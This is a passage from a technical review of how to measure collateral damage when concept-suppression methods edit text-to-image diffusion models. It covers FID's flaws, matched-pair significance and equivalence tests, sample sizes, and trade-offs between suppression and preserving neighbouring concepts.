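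In EMMA, FID improved while the edited models became worse at drawing the controls. The table shows the results for ESD before and after suppression.

| Category of target | FID (lower is better) | Random controls drawn | Similar controls drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42.85 → 34.81 | 94.4% → 87.8% | 94.5% → 74.6% |
| Celebrities | 130.03 → 84.20 | 78.7% → 78.1% | 82.2% → 68.6% |
| Painting styles | 111.10 → 86.44 | 67.5% → 31.3% | 68.7% → 20.0% |
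| Unsafe content | 76.95 → 69.66 | 95.1% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 48.0% |
| Company logos | 97.00 → 75.87 | 43.5% → 31.1% | 39.2% → 27.1% |

The likely reason is the choice of images. Wei and colleagues compared 40,504 real COCO photographs with a combined set of images from target and control prompts. For each object, the full test has 930 images from target prompts and 600 from control prompts, so suppression is meant to change most of the set. If the edited model produces an ordinary street scene for a Monet prompt, the set becomes more like COCO's everyday photographs and FID improves, whether Monet was the target or a control. These FID figures therefore can't support the conclusion Wei and colleagues draw from them, that most methods maintain image quality.

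Moon and colleagues left out the target prompts, generating images from 30,000 COCO captions and comparing them with real COCO photographs. This test is cleaner, but it still did not reveal a large loss. When the target was a painting style, MACE's average FID was 13.094, slightly better than the base model's 13.203, while its pinpoint-ness, the share of neighbouring concepts drawn correctly, fell from 69.8% to 46.9%. The same happened with celebrities and with cartoon and game characters.

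Part of the explanation is that COCO captions rarely mention the target's neighbours, such as other painters. But the images generated from these captions were also worse. Their average score from ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences to rate how well an image suits its prompt, fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.022 for MACE.

### Recent criticism of FID

COCO may be a particularly poor reference set for FID. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that HUB uses, and raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. ImageReward scores generally improved with more steps, but FID got worse against COCO and better against two collections of face photographs. On COCO, FID was more closely related to how much of the photographs' variety the generated images covered (R² = 0.83)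 than to how realistic the images were (R² = 0.68). Each correlation is based on only eight step counts, so the gap between them is uncertain. FID still depended on the choice of reference photographs when Lee and Pak replaced Inception with a newer network, a version of DINO.

Chen (2026) produced a more extreme failure in *What FID Hides*. Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The results still look like noise to a person. Their FID was 24.7, which is lower, and so better, than the 58.6 for a set of real photographs that Chen had held back. No suppression method would produce such images by accident, but the experiment proves that images can have a good FID without depicting anything.

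The real photographs scored so badly because FID is too high when the sets are small. In another of Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real CIFAR images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 2.0 with 25,000. An FID for lynxes alone, based on a few hundred images, may therefore depend more on the number of images than on the edit. The average LPIPS, CLIP or DINO distance between matched images doesn't have this bias.

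*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that FID also changes with how software resizes and compresses images, and that degrading the images further can even improve the score. The tester should therefore save and resize both models' images in the same way. Celebrity controls raise another concern because, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes from earlier research, a network trained on ImageNet can be misleading about faces.

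### Using the base model as the reference

HUB also includes a variant, FID-SD, which replaces the real photographs with the base model's images from the same captions. This suits the question better because the developer wants the edited model to behave like the base model, whether or not its images resemble COCO photographs. The base model's FID-SD is zero by definition, so no edited model can score lower. The table compares the measures for painting styles, in order of FID-SD.

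| Model | FID | FID-SD | ImageReward | Neighbours drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.20 | 0 | 0.172 | 69.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 13.27 | 2.31 | 0.161 | 67.6% |
| UCE | 13.56 | 2.71 | 0.185 | 69.6% |
| MACE | 13.09 | 3.76 | 0.022 | 46.9% |
| Receler | 14.70 | 4.20 | 0.012 | 33.7% |
| ESD | 14.41 | 4.35 | −0.017 | 38.4% |
| SLD | 16.75 | 4.84 | 0.051 | 56.3% |
| SA | 26.94 | 24.70 | −0.281 | 12.7% |

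FID-SD ranks MACE behind Concept Ablation and UCE, which this evidence supports, while ordinary FID ranks it ahead of both. All the measures show severe damage for SA, so even ordinary FID can detect damage that large.

SLD shows a limit of FID-SD. It changed the caption images more than any other method except SA, but preserved neighbours better than MACE, Receler and ESD. Its steering may alter the look of most pictures without removing what they show. FID-SD, like the paired distances, does not distinguish that kind of change from real damage.

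Low FID-SD scores are also hard to interpret. UCE drew almost exactly as many neighbours as the base model, yet its FID-SD was 2.71. Some of that may be harmless change, and some may come from the limited number of images, though sharing captions should reduce the second effect. A harmless edit would provide a noise floor here too. The tester could also calculate FID-SD on neighbour prompts, as Upman and colleagues did for SpongeBob and the other controls for Snoopy, but would need the same large number of images for every comparison.

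Measures that compare whole sets can, however, detect a loss of variety. If the edited model drew every lynx in the same pose, all 400 neighbour pairs might count as retained, and each picture might get a good artefact score. FID would probably rise, but it would not show whether the images had become less varied or more so. Chen's proposed replacement, ZID, shows the direction of the change when the data make it clear. A simpler check is to measure the average distance between images that each model makes from one prompt with different seeds. If that distance falls sharply after suppression, the edited model is drawing much the same lynx every time.

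## How many prompts and images are needed, and how sure the result is

In the invented example with 400 matched pairs in each group, suppressing "cat" lowered the score for the neighbours by 15 percentage points and for the unrelated concepts by 1 point. Different seeds or prompts would have given slightly different figures. The tester therefore needs to know how much the results could vary by chance, and whether 400 pairs are enough to distinguish a small loss from none.

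### The margin of error for matched pairs

Score each pair 1 if the edited model lost the concept, −1 if it gained it and 0 if the two models agree. The net drop is the average of these scores. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured drop and the one an unlimited number of similar pairs would give, is

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n,

where n is the number of pairs. For neighbours this is √(75 + 15 − 60² / 400) / 400 = 9 / 400, or 2.25 points. For unrelated concepts it is √(10 + 6 − 4² / 400) / 400, or 1.0 point. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 10.6 to 19.4 points for neighbours and from −1.0 to 3.0 for unrelated concepts. The neighbour excess of 14 points combines both errors. Its standard error is √(2.25² + 1.0²), or about 2.5 points, and its interval runs from 9.2 to 18.8.

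If the tester treated the two models' images as separate samples instead of matched pairs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.0 for unrelated concepts, and 2.6 instead of 2.25 for neighbours. The difference is smaller for neighbours because the two models disagree about them more often. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the same variance formula to compare language models before and after an alteration. They calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be when the original model answers half the questions correctly and the two versions disagree on a tenth of them.

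McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the edit had no net effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained),

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time by chance. It is 60² / 90 = 40 for neighbours, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For unrelated concepts it is 4² / 16 = 1. An edit with no net effect would give a value at least that large about 32% of the time, which statisticians write as p = 0.32.

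Software offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They recommend the "mid-p" version and advise against two popular ones, the "exact conditional" test and the version with a "continuity correction", because both are too cautious and so miss real differences. For the unrelated concepts, those two give p = 0.45 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.33.

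### Showing that the damage is small

The lack of a significant difference does not show that unrelated concepts were unharmed, because a small enough test will produce that result whatever the edit has done. With only 20 neighbour pairs, of which three were lost and none gained, the drop would again be 15 points, but McNemar's statistic would be 3, which is not significant.

An equivalence test addresses the developer's claim directly. In the usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the tester first declares a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a drop and a gain larger than the margin. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

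For the unrelated concepts, the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.0, or −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the set passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 2. That failure leaves open whether the edit did more than 2 points of damage, because the interval includes both zero and values slightly above 2. The neighbours' interval, 11.3 to 18.7 points, lies entirely above both margins.

The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because someone who already knows that the interval ends at 2.6 can choose a margin of 3 and pass. This precaution seems to be rare in the closely related field of language model compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

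The right margin depends on the use. A margin of 5 points allows a net loss of up to one bicycle in every 20 requests, which may be tolerable for a hobbyist's tool but not for a commercial service. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is practical, but it bases the margin on the tester's resources rather than on what users would notice.

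A developer who worries only about damage could test just the upper limit. The lower limit is still worth checking here because a control score well above the base model's can mean the measurement is faulty, as with EMMA's celebrities.

### Four seeds are not four prompts

These calculations assume that the 400 pairs are independent. But they might come from 100 prompts with four seeds each, the number SEE uses. If the edit spoils "a lynx crossing a frozen river" with one seed, it is more likely to spoil it with the other three, so extra seeds add less information than new prompts would.

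With m seeds per prompt and a correlation of r between the scores of pairs from the same prompt, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

If r is 0.3, using four seeds per prompt multiplies the variance by 1.9 and the standard error by 1.38. The 400 pairs then give about as much precision as 210 independent pairs. The standard error rises to 3.1 points for neighbours and 1.4 for unrelated concepts. The neighbours' loss is still far too large to be due to chance. The 90% interval for unrelated concepts widens to between −1.3 and 3.3 points, which still passes with a 5-point margin but would no longer pass with a 3-point margin.

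The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a tester can calculate the adjusted error directly from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two language models on groups of related questions. To apply it to matched images, the tester subtracts the overall net drop from every pair's score, adds up the results within each prompt, squares each prompt's total and sums the squares. Taking the square root of that sum and then dividing by the number of pairs gives the clustered standard error. In Miller's calculations for single models, clustering raised the standard error by about 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another.

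Resampling gives much the same answer without a formula. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026), a study of automatic prompt rewriting for image generators, has 12 paired differences for each prompt, from four generators and three seeds. It draws 200 whole prompts at random, repeating this 100,000 times to see how much the average varies. Drawing individual images instead would separate results that share a prompt and make the average look more certain than it is.

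The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of images between prompts and seeds. EMMA uses 30 images for each control prompt. With a correlation of 0.3, those 30 images would be worth about three independent ones, so 30 different prompts with one seed each would be far more informative. A few seeds per prompt still help distinguish a prompt that the edit reliably spoils from one unlucky picture.

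### Claims about concepts in general

Prompts are also grouped by concept. If all the neighbour prompts are about lynxes and cheetahs, the tester can learn a lot about those two animals but little about others that resemble cats.

In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues list CLIP's recognition rates for nine animals that resemble a cat, a goat or a seal. When AdvUnlearn suppressed the target, recognition fell by 1 percentage point for tigers, 3 for dolphins and 4 for sheep, but by 32 for ibexes and 47 for sea lions. The average drop across the nine was 15 points. With 100 independent images of each animal from each model, the standard error for these particular nine animals would be about 1.5 points, giving an interval of roughly 12 to 18.

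For a claim about similar animals in general, the nine animals are the sample. Their drops have a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 15.4 / √9, or 5.1 points. With so few animals, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from 3 to 27 points. Even this is probably too narrow, since the nine animals belong to only three targets and the tester did not choose them at random. Generating more pictures of the same animals would hardly narrow the interval. To reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, the tester would need about 38 animals.

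*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), a study of how varied generators' images are, repeated its comparisons with fewer and fewer concepts. Reducing the set to 74 concepts changed none of the conclusions. With much smaller sets, previously significant differences between models, such as the one between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5, were no longer significant. The number of concepts needed will differ for suppression, but a tester can run the same check by dropping concepts at random and seeing when the conclusions change.

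### The significance test in EraseBench

Amara and colleagues also ran a significance test on collateral damage. They suppressed the concepts of cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh's style, and scored 6,246 text-image pairs with Gecko, the question-answering score. Each text-image pair is one image with its prompt, so there are far fewer matched pairs. On prompts for concepts that should have survived, the average score fell by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.8 with MACE and 9.0 with AdvUnlearn.

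McNemar's test needs yes-or-no results, but Gecko gives partial credit, so Amara and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences within matched pairs by size, ignoring their direction, then compares the total rank of the drops with that of the gains. All three drops were significant at the 0.01 level.

The results for MACE and AdvUnlearn are strong, but UCE's is less certain. The published standard errors are 0.7 for the base model and 0.8 for UCE. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points, so UCE's drop of 3.4 points is more than three standard errors. But Amara and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and describe no adjustment for correlation between images from the same prompt. If that correlation were 0.3, the standard error would nearly double to 2.0 points, and UCE's drop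 would not be significant even at the 5% level. The other two drops would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

Using the matched pairs would reduce the error further, so UCE's drop may well be real. Regrouping the Gecko scores by prompt would show how much of the apparent certainty remains. Even with both changes, four targets would be a weak basis for a claim about suppression in general.

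### Many controls, many false alarms

If an edit harms none of 20 control concepts, testing each one separately at the 5% level still produces one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

In HUB's test, correct images of bananas fell from eight out of ten to one out of ten when Receler suppressed Pikachu. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two small, separate samples, gives p = 0.005. That would be convincing if bananas were the only thing tested, but it is less convincing because the researchers picked this term out of the 100 near Pikachu. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005, and the banana result misses that. The evidence that Receler damages Pikachu's neighbours comes from the whole set of terms, which is a far larger sample than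 the images for any one term.

Strict correction makes real damage to a single concept harder to detect. A false alarm usually means the developer has to generate some extra images, while missed damage reaches users. It therefore makes sense to test the average drop first, as the main result, and treat large drops in individual concepts as provisional. Retesting those concepts with new prompts and seeds will show which losses are real and give fairer estimates of their size, since the worst result out of 20 is likely to be partly bad luck.

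The opposite claim, that none of the 20 concepts was harmed, is much harder to support because every concept has to pass its own equivalence test. Even if all 20 are unharmed, when each has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1%.

Software can handle much of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for language-model tests that combines paired comparisons, clustered errors and corrections for multiple tests. The same calculations would work for a table of matched images.

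### Running the suppression again

All the margins so far apply to one edited model. Many suppression methods involve random choices during training, so a second run with the same settings produces a slightly different model, which may damage different concepts. Generating more images from the first model does not measure this variation.

*HOSE* (2026), which introduces another suppression method, reports a consistent reduction in exposed body parts across five independent runs. This suggests that the suppression is repeatable, but collateral damage could vary more between runs. Singh found large variation of this kind in compressed language models. Changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate the compression reversed which of two methods scored better in five out of eight comparisons.

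A developer releasing a particular model can ignore this variation, because the test applies to that model. A researcher who claims that a method does little damage needs several runs, unless the method is a closed-form edit such as UCE, which should give essentially the same weights every time.

### How many pairs for a 2-point drop

Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to matched images that either show the concept or don't, is

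n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where d is the share of pairs on which the two models disagree and δ is the drop to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. In the example, the models disagree on 16 of the 400 unrelated pairs, so d is 0.04. For a 2-point drop, n = 7.85 × 0.0396 / 0.0004, or about 780 pairs.

Showing that the damage is below 2 points takes a larger sample. When the true drop is zero, Lakens's formula replaces the first bracket with (1.645 + 1.28)², because the result must pass two tests at once. Singh's version uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, so its sample sizes give about a 60% chance of passing rather than the intended 80%.

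| Goal | Pairs needed if the models disagree on 4% | Pairs needed if they disagree on 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a true drop of 2 points | 780 | 4,400 |
| Show that the change is within 2 points, if the true drop is zero | 860 | 4,800 |
| Show that the change is within 2 points, if the true drop is 1 point | 2,500 | 13,900 |

The right-hand column uses the neighbours' disagreement rate. Neighbours need more than five times as many pairs because the edit turns so many of their successes into failures and failures into successes. The last row needs the most pairs because a true drop of 1 point is only 1 point below the margin. Halving the drop to detect, or halving the margin when the true drop is zero, roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

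These figures assume independent pairs. With four seeds per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt, the requirement rises from 780 pairs to about 1,480, or 370 prompts and 2,960 images across the two models. Those numbers apply to the average over a group of controls. Detecting a 2-point drop in bicycles alone requires that many images of bicycles.

The disagreement rate is unknown before the test, but the tester can estimate it from the tuning prompts. If the required number is too large, the tester can declare a wider margin before starting, or report the drop with its interval without claiming equivalence.

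## Comparing methods and strengths: weighing suppression against damage

A method that barely changes the generator will do little damage, but it will also do little to suppress the target. Konovalova and colleagues got a result like this when they used ESD to suppress Snoopy in the full version of Flux.1. Snoopy's CLIP score, which falls as the images look less like Snoopy, only dropped from 27.4 to 26.8. For each of the five control concepts, the FID between images generated before and after suppression was below 10, compared with 27 to 37 for their own steering method, SHIFT. ESD therefore changed the controls much less, but SHIFT suppressed Snoopy far more, cutting its CLIP score to 16.4.

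A low rate for the target can be just as misleading, because a model that no longer follows prompts rarely produces the target either. *OPSD-Erase* compares its method with an adaptation of ESD on Z-Image, a recent generator. Harmful content appeared in 1.3% of images with the adapted ESD and 4.1% with OPSD-Erase. But the adapted ESD lowered the model's score from 61.2 to 14.5 on GenEval, which tests whether a model draws what the prompt describes. OPSD-Erase lowered it to 55.2.

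### Suppression and damage in one score

In the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues combine suppression and damage in a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/(1 − G) + 1/S).

E is how often a classifier still recognises the target, G is the same rate for the target's synonyms, and S is how often it recognises the concepts that should survive.

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so a method can't make up for weak suppression by preserving everything else. In the MACE paper's test on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Concept Ablation left the other nine classes almost untouched, at 98.6%, but it also left the target at 98.3% and its synonyms at 83.4%. A plain average of the three components would be about 39 out of 100, but the harmonic mean was 3.6.

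Amara and colleagues use the same formula in EraseBench, with concepts related to the target for S. These are their results for visually similar objects:

| Model | Target recognised (E) | Synonyms recognised (G) | Similar concepts recognised (S) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 16.0 |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 77.6 |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 49.3 |

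The two scores work out as follows:

Receler: 3 / (1/0.919 + 1/0.800 + 1/0.654) = 3 / 3.867 = 0.776

UCE: 3 / (1/0.582 + 1/0.317 + 1/0.827) = 3 / 6.082 = 0.493.

Receler scores far higher than UCE, although it damages similar concepts by about 20 points and UCE damages them by about 2. One reason is that two of the three components measure suppression. The other is that UCE's lowest component, synonym suppression, has the largest effect on its score, because the effect of a small change in a component is inversely proportional to the component's square. For UCE, suppressing synonyms by one more point raises the score as much as preserving similar concepts by (82.7 / 31.7)² = 6.8 more points. Lu and colleagues leave out synonyms when the targets are celebrities. Doing the same here would shrink Receler's lead from 28 points to 8.

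Whether Receler should rank first depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. For every 100 requests for the target, Receler produces about 34 fewer unwanted images than UCE. For every 100 requests for a similar concept, it fails about 17 more times. If users ask for similar concepts ten times as often as for the target, Receler is the better choice only if an unwanted image does at least five times as much harm as a failed request. That is much more plausible when the target is sexual images of a real person than when it is cats. The case for UCE is also stronger if a separate filter checks the finished images for the target.

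The ranking of methods also depends on how the concepts are related. For painters, MACE scored 61.7, UCE 60.0 and Receler 41.0. UCE ranked first for commonly paired concepts, such as sun and moon, but last for subsets and supersets.

Even the unedited model scored 29.3 for painters, because CLIP often failed to recognise their styles in its images. Dividing each rate by the unedited model's rate would bring that score to zero and widen MACE's narrow lead over UCE to 64.9 against 55.8.

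### HUB's ranking of seven methods

Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on nine measures and averaged each method's ranks. No method ranked first on every measure. The table shows the ranks for three of the measures and the average rank across all nine, where 1 is best.

| Method | Removing the target | Preserving neighbours | Drawing the rest of the image | Average of nine ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
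| UCE | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Receler | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3.3 |
| SLD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| ESD | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.0 |
| MACE | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| SA | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.7 |

UCE has the best average rank despite coming sixth at removing the target. Three of the nine measures concern suppression (with ordinary, translated and optimised prompts), five concern preservation (image quality or how well images match their prompts), and one is computing time. A plain average therefore gives suppression less weight than preservation, whereas EraseBench's formula gives it more. If the ranks are averaged within the suppression and preservation groups, and the two results are then averaged, Receler comes first with 2.8 and UCE second with 3.4. This leaves out computing time, and UCE would lead again if time counted as a third group.

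Ranks also discard the size of each difference. SLD and MACE are one place apart at drawing the rest of the image, with scores of 56.9% and 56.6%. ESD and MACE are also one place apart, but their scores differ by almost two points.

A single score can still help a developer shortlist from dozens of methods, and a harmonic mean quickly rules out those that do almost nothing. Requiring one also prevents researchers from reporting only their favourable results. But very different failures can produce the same score. For painters in EraseBench, ESD and AdvUnlearn both scored 47.7. ESD preserved similar painters better, with CLIP recognising them in 40.3% of its images against 27.4% of AdvUnlearn's, but it also left far more of the target's synonyms unsuppressed (61.9% against 37.4%). The score should be reported with its components so that developers can see these differences.

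Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the formula is the same. UCE scored 85.5 in the MACE paper, where S was the recognition rate for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. UCE also suppressed its targets much more strongly there than in EraseBench.

### Varying the strength

Most methods have a setting that trades suppression against damage. In steering methods, it is how strongly the method changes the network's signals. *EraseAnything++* (2026), a method for newer generators, explicitly limits how much preservation may worsen. Loosening that limit reduced detected nudity but degraded unrelated content. Testing a method at one setting shows only one point on this trade-off, and comparing two methods this way may mostly reflect the settings their developers chose.

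SHIFT measures both suppression and damage across a range of strengths. To suppress Snoopy, Konovalova and colleagues ran the fast version of Flux.1 on 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned him. They averaged the differences in the network's signals and subtracted a multiple of that average during generation. The table shows the results, with the control figures averaged over Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator.

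| Strength | Snoopy, CLIP score | Controls, CLIP score | Controls, FID from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.0 | 25.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| 15 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 25.5 | 43.2 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 50.4 |

The images change even at strength 0 because SHIFT also steers the text encoder's summary of the prompt, at a fixed strength.

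The controls' FID rises from the start, but their CLIP score hardly changes until strength 20. Up to that point, the edit seems to change the control pictures without much weakening their match to the prompts. Going from 15 to 20 lowers Snoopy's score by 2.8 points and raises the controls' FID by 4.5. The last step, from 20 to 25, lowers Snoopy's score by less (2.0 points) and raises the FID by more (7.2), so a developer with no fixed requirement for suppression might reasonably stop at 20.

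Nominal strength settings are not comparable across configurations. SHIFT has an optional gate that weakens the steering when a prompt has little to do with the target. With the gate on, a nominal strength of 225 gave a typical effective strength between 0.7 and 10.9, depending on the kind of harmful content targeted. The plot should therefore have the suppression achieved on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis.

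The developer needs a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing the strength, such as using the weakest setting that leaves cats in no more than 5% of images from the tuning prompts. The reported figures still come from the held-out prompts.

### Comparing methods at equal suppression

Two methods will rarely reach the same suppression on held-out prompts, so it helps to test each at a few strengths chosen beforehand and interpolate. Suppose method A leaves cats in 3% of images at one strength, where recognition of neighbours falls by 14 points, and in 7% at another, where it falls by 8. The estimated fall at 5% is then 11 points. If method B leaves cats in 5% of images and recognition of neighbours falls by 9 points, B is better at that level of suppression. The ranking may reverse at other levels, in which case the better method depends on how much suppression the developer needs.

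How closely two methods are matched on suppression can change the size of one's advantage over the other. Konovalova and colleagues compared SHIFT with and without its gate when the target was nudity. The gated version left 105 exposed body parts and raised FID on COCO captions by 0.28. They compared this with an ungated version that left 85 and raised FID by 0.67, and described the suppression as comparable. The ungated version at a lower strength is a closer match, leaving 112 and raising FID by 0.53. With this match, the gate's apparent advantage in FID falls from 0.39 to 0.25. Without confidence intervals, it is unclear whether a difference of 0.25 is more than chance.

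Their test on Van Gogh's style is a more convincing comparison. GPT-4o judged whether each image was in the requested artist's style:

| Model | Van Gogh recognised | Four other painters recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.1, fast version | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| UCE | 23.3% | 75.4% |
| SHIFT | 20.0% | 81.3% |

SHIFT removed slightly more of the target than UCE did, and it lowered the other painters' scores by 3 points, compared with 9 for UCE. UCE did worse despite having an advantage, because its retain set included Rembrandt and Warhol, two of the four controls.

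Methods that suppress a concept about equally well often differ widely in the damage they do. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues compared seven methods. All seven left the target in under 5% of images from plain prompts, but they differed by up to 23 points in how well they preserved unrelated concepts. Li and colleagues tested two methods on Stable Diffusion 3 that suppressed the target in 97.8% and 96.8% of images. The first had a CLIP score of 15.2 for general image generation and the second had 24.8, so choosing the method with slightly better suppression would have meant much more damage.

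### Is some damage unavoidable?

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* argues that methods should be compared along a Pareto frontier, the set of results where nobody can improve suppression without causing more damage. The paper proves a lower limit on the damage, under certain assumptions:

damage ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

Here κ is the share of the target's region in the network's signals that overlaps with other concepts, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. L measures how sharply the chance of drawing a concept can change as the signals move. More overlap or more thorough suppression raises the limit. "Damage" in the formula means how far the signals move on average for other prompts, so the proof alone doesn't show that users would see worse pictures.

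None of the thirteen methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 combined strong suppression with well-preserved neighbours. With STEREO, the target appeared for only 3.5% of indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse, but the method scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving neighbours. The steering method SEOT scored 85.1 for neighbours, but the target appeared 24.5% of the time.

Some of this apparent damage is probably successful suppression. The neighbours listed for "dog" include puppies and labradors, those for "cat" include kittens, and those for "horse" include mares and foals. A model that can't draw a mare after a developer suppresses horses is working as intended. Mares alone give an overlap of 0.78 for "horse", compared with 0.81 for all its neighbours. STEREO's lowest preservation score, 1.8 for "dog", is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off. Its score of only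 32.0 for "castle" is stronger evidence, because fortresses and palaces are fairer controls. A better estimate of the limit would leave out every neighbour that falls under the target concept.

### Change outside the target's region

When the target is a small object, the tester can measure damage within the same picture. Konovalova and colleagues used SHIFT to remove glasses, hats and smiles from images of people. They located the target's region automatically and measured the LPIPS distance between the steered and unsteered images outside it. Two people who didn't know which images were steered judged whether the target was still present.

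Averaged over the three targets, the base model drew the target in 85.0% of images. At strengths of 10, 20 and 30, this fell to 79.5%, 72.1% and 49.1%, while the distance outside the region rose to 0.27, 0.42 and 0.54. At strength 10, the distance had already reached half its value at strength 30, but the target rate had fallen by only 5.5 of the eventual 35.9 points. Much of the change outside the region may be a general rearrangement of the picture that has little to do with hats or glasses. Steering equally hard in a random direction would show how much.

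Konovalova and colleagues note that SHIFT may change the pose or composition, and they don't claim that it leaves the background unchanged. A different background may not matter for an ordinary text-to-image request, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to keep a particular picture and remove only the hat.

### Do the older findings hold for newer generators?

The trade-off between suppression and damage also appears in newer generators, but method rankings from older generators do not reliably hold for them. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in a transformer and have no separate cross-attention layers, so developers must adapt methods that edit those layers. Researchers still use older generators, and Upman and colleagues ran all their 2026 experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

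ESD's results can vary widely when it is adapted to other models. In the full version of Flux.1, it barely affected Snoopy but reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style from 68.3% to 20.0%, while recognition of four other painters fell by 16 points. On Z-Image, the ESD-style method suppressed "cat" with little general damage, lowering the GenEval score from 61.2 to 55.5. Suppressing ten objects together lowered it to 15.2. Konovalova and colleagues note that several older methods had no recommended settings for Flux, so some of the poor results may reflect bad tuning.

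Damage to similar concepts also seems to carry over to other models. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* found it again on Flux and showed that it increased with overlap on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. When SHIFT suppressed Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the FID was 37.0 for Mickey Mouse and 1.6 for legislators. SHIFT's gate partly causes this difference, since it reduces the steering for prompts unlike the target. Without the gate, on the fast version of Flux at a strength of 20, the difference was much smaller (51.7 against 40.4).

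A list of neighbouring concepts may need rebuilding for each model. In SDXL's CLIP text embeddings, nine of ten tested concepts fell in overlapping regions, but the T5 text encoder in Flux showed no measurable overlap for any of five targets. The damage in Flux may therefore not come from overlap in the text encoder, and a list based on CLIP similarity, like HUB's, could miss some concepts at risk.

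Tests of neighbouring concepts on these generators are still small. Konovalova and colleagues used five control concepts for Snoopy. *OPSD-Erase* relies on general benchmarks, so its tests of a model that turns cats into dogs don't show how the change affected images of tigers. Scores on those benchmarks can also vary for reasons unrelated to damage. The GenEval score fell by 3.7 points when OPSD-Erase suppressed only cats, but by 1.1 points when it suppressed cats and nine other objects together.
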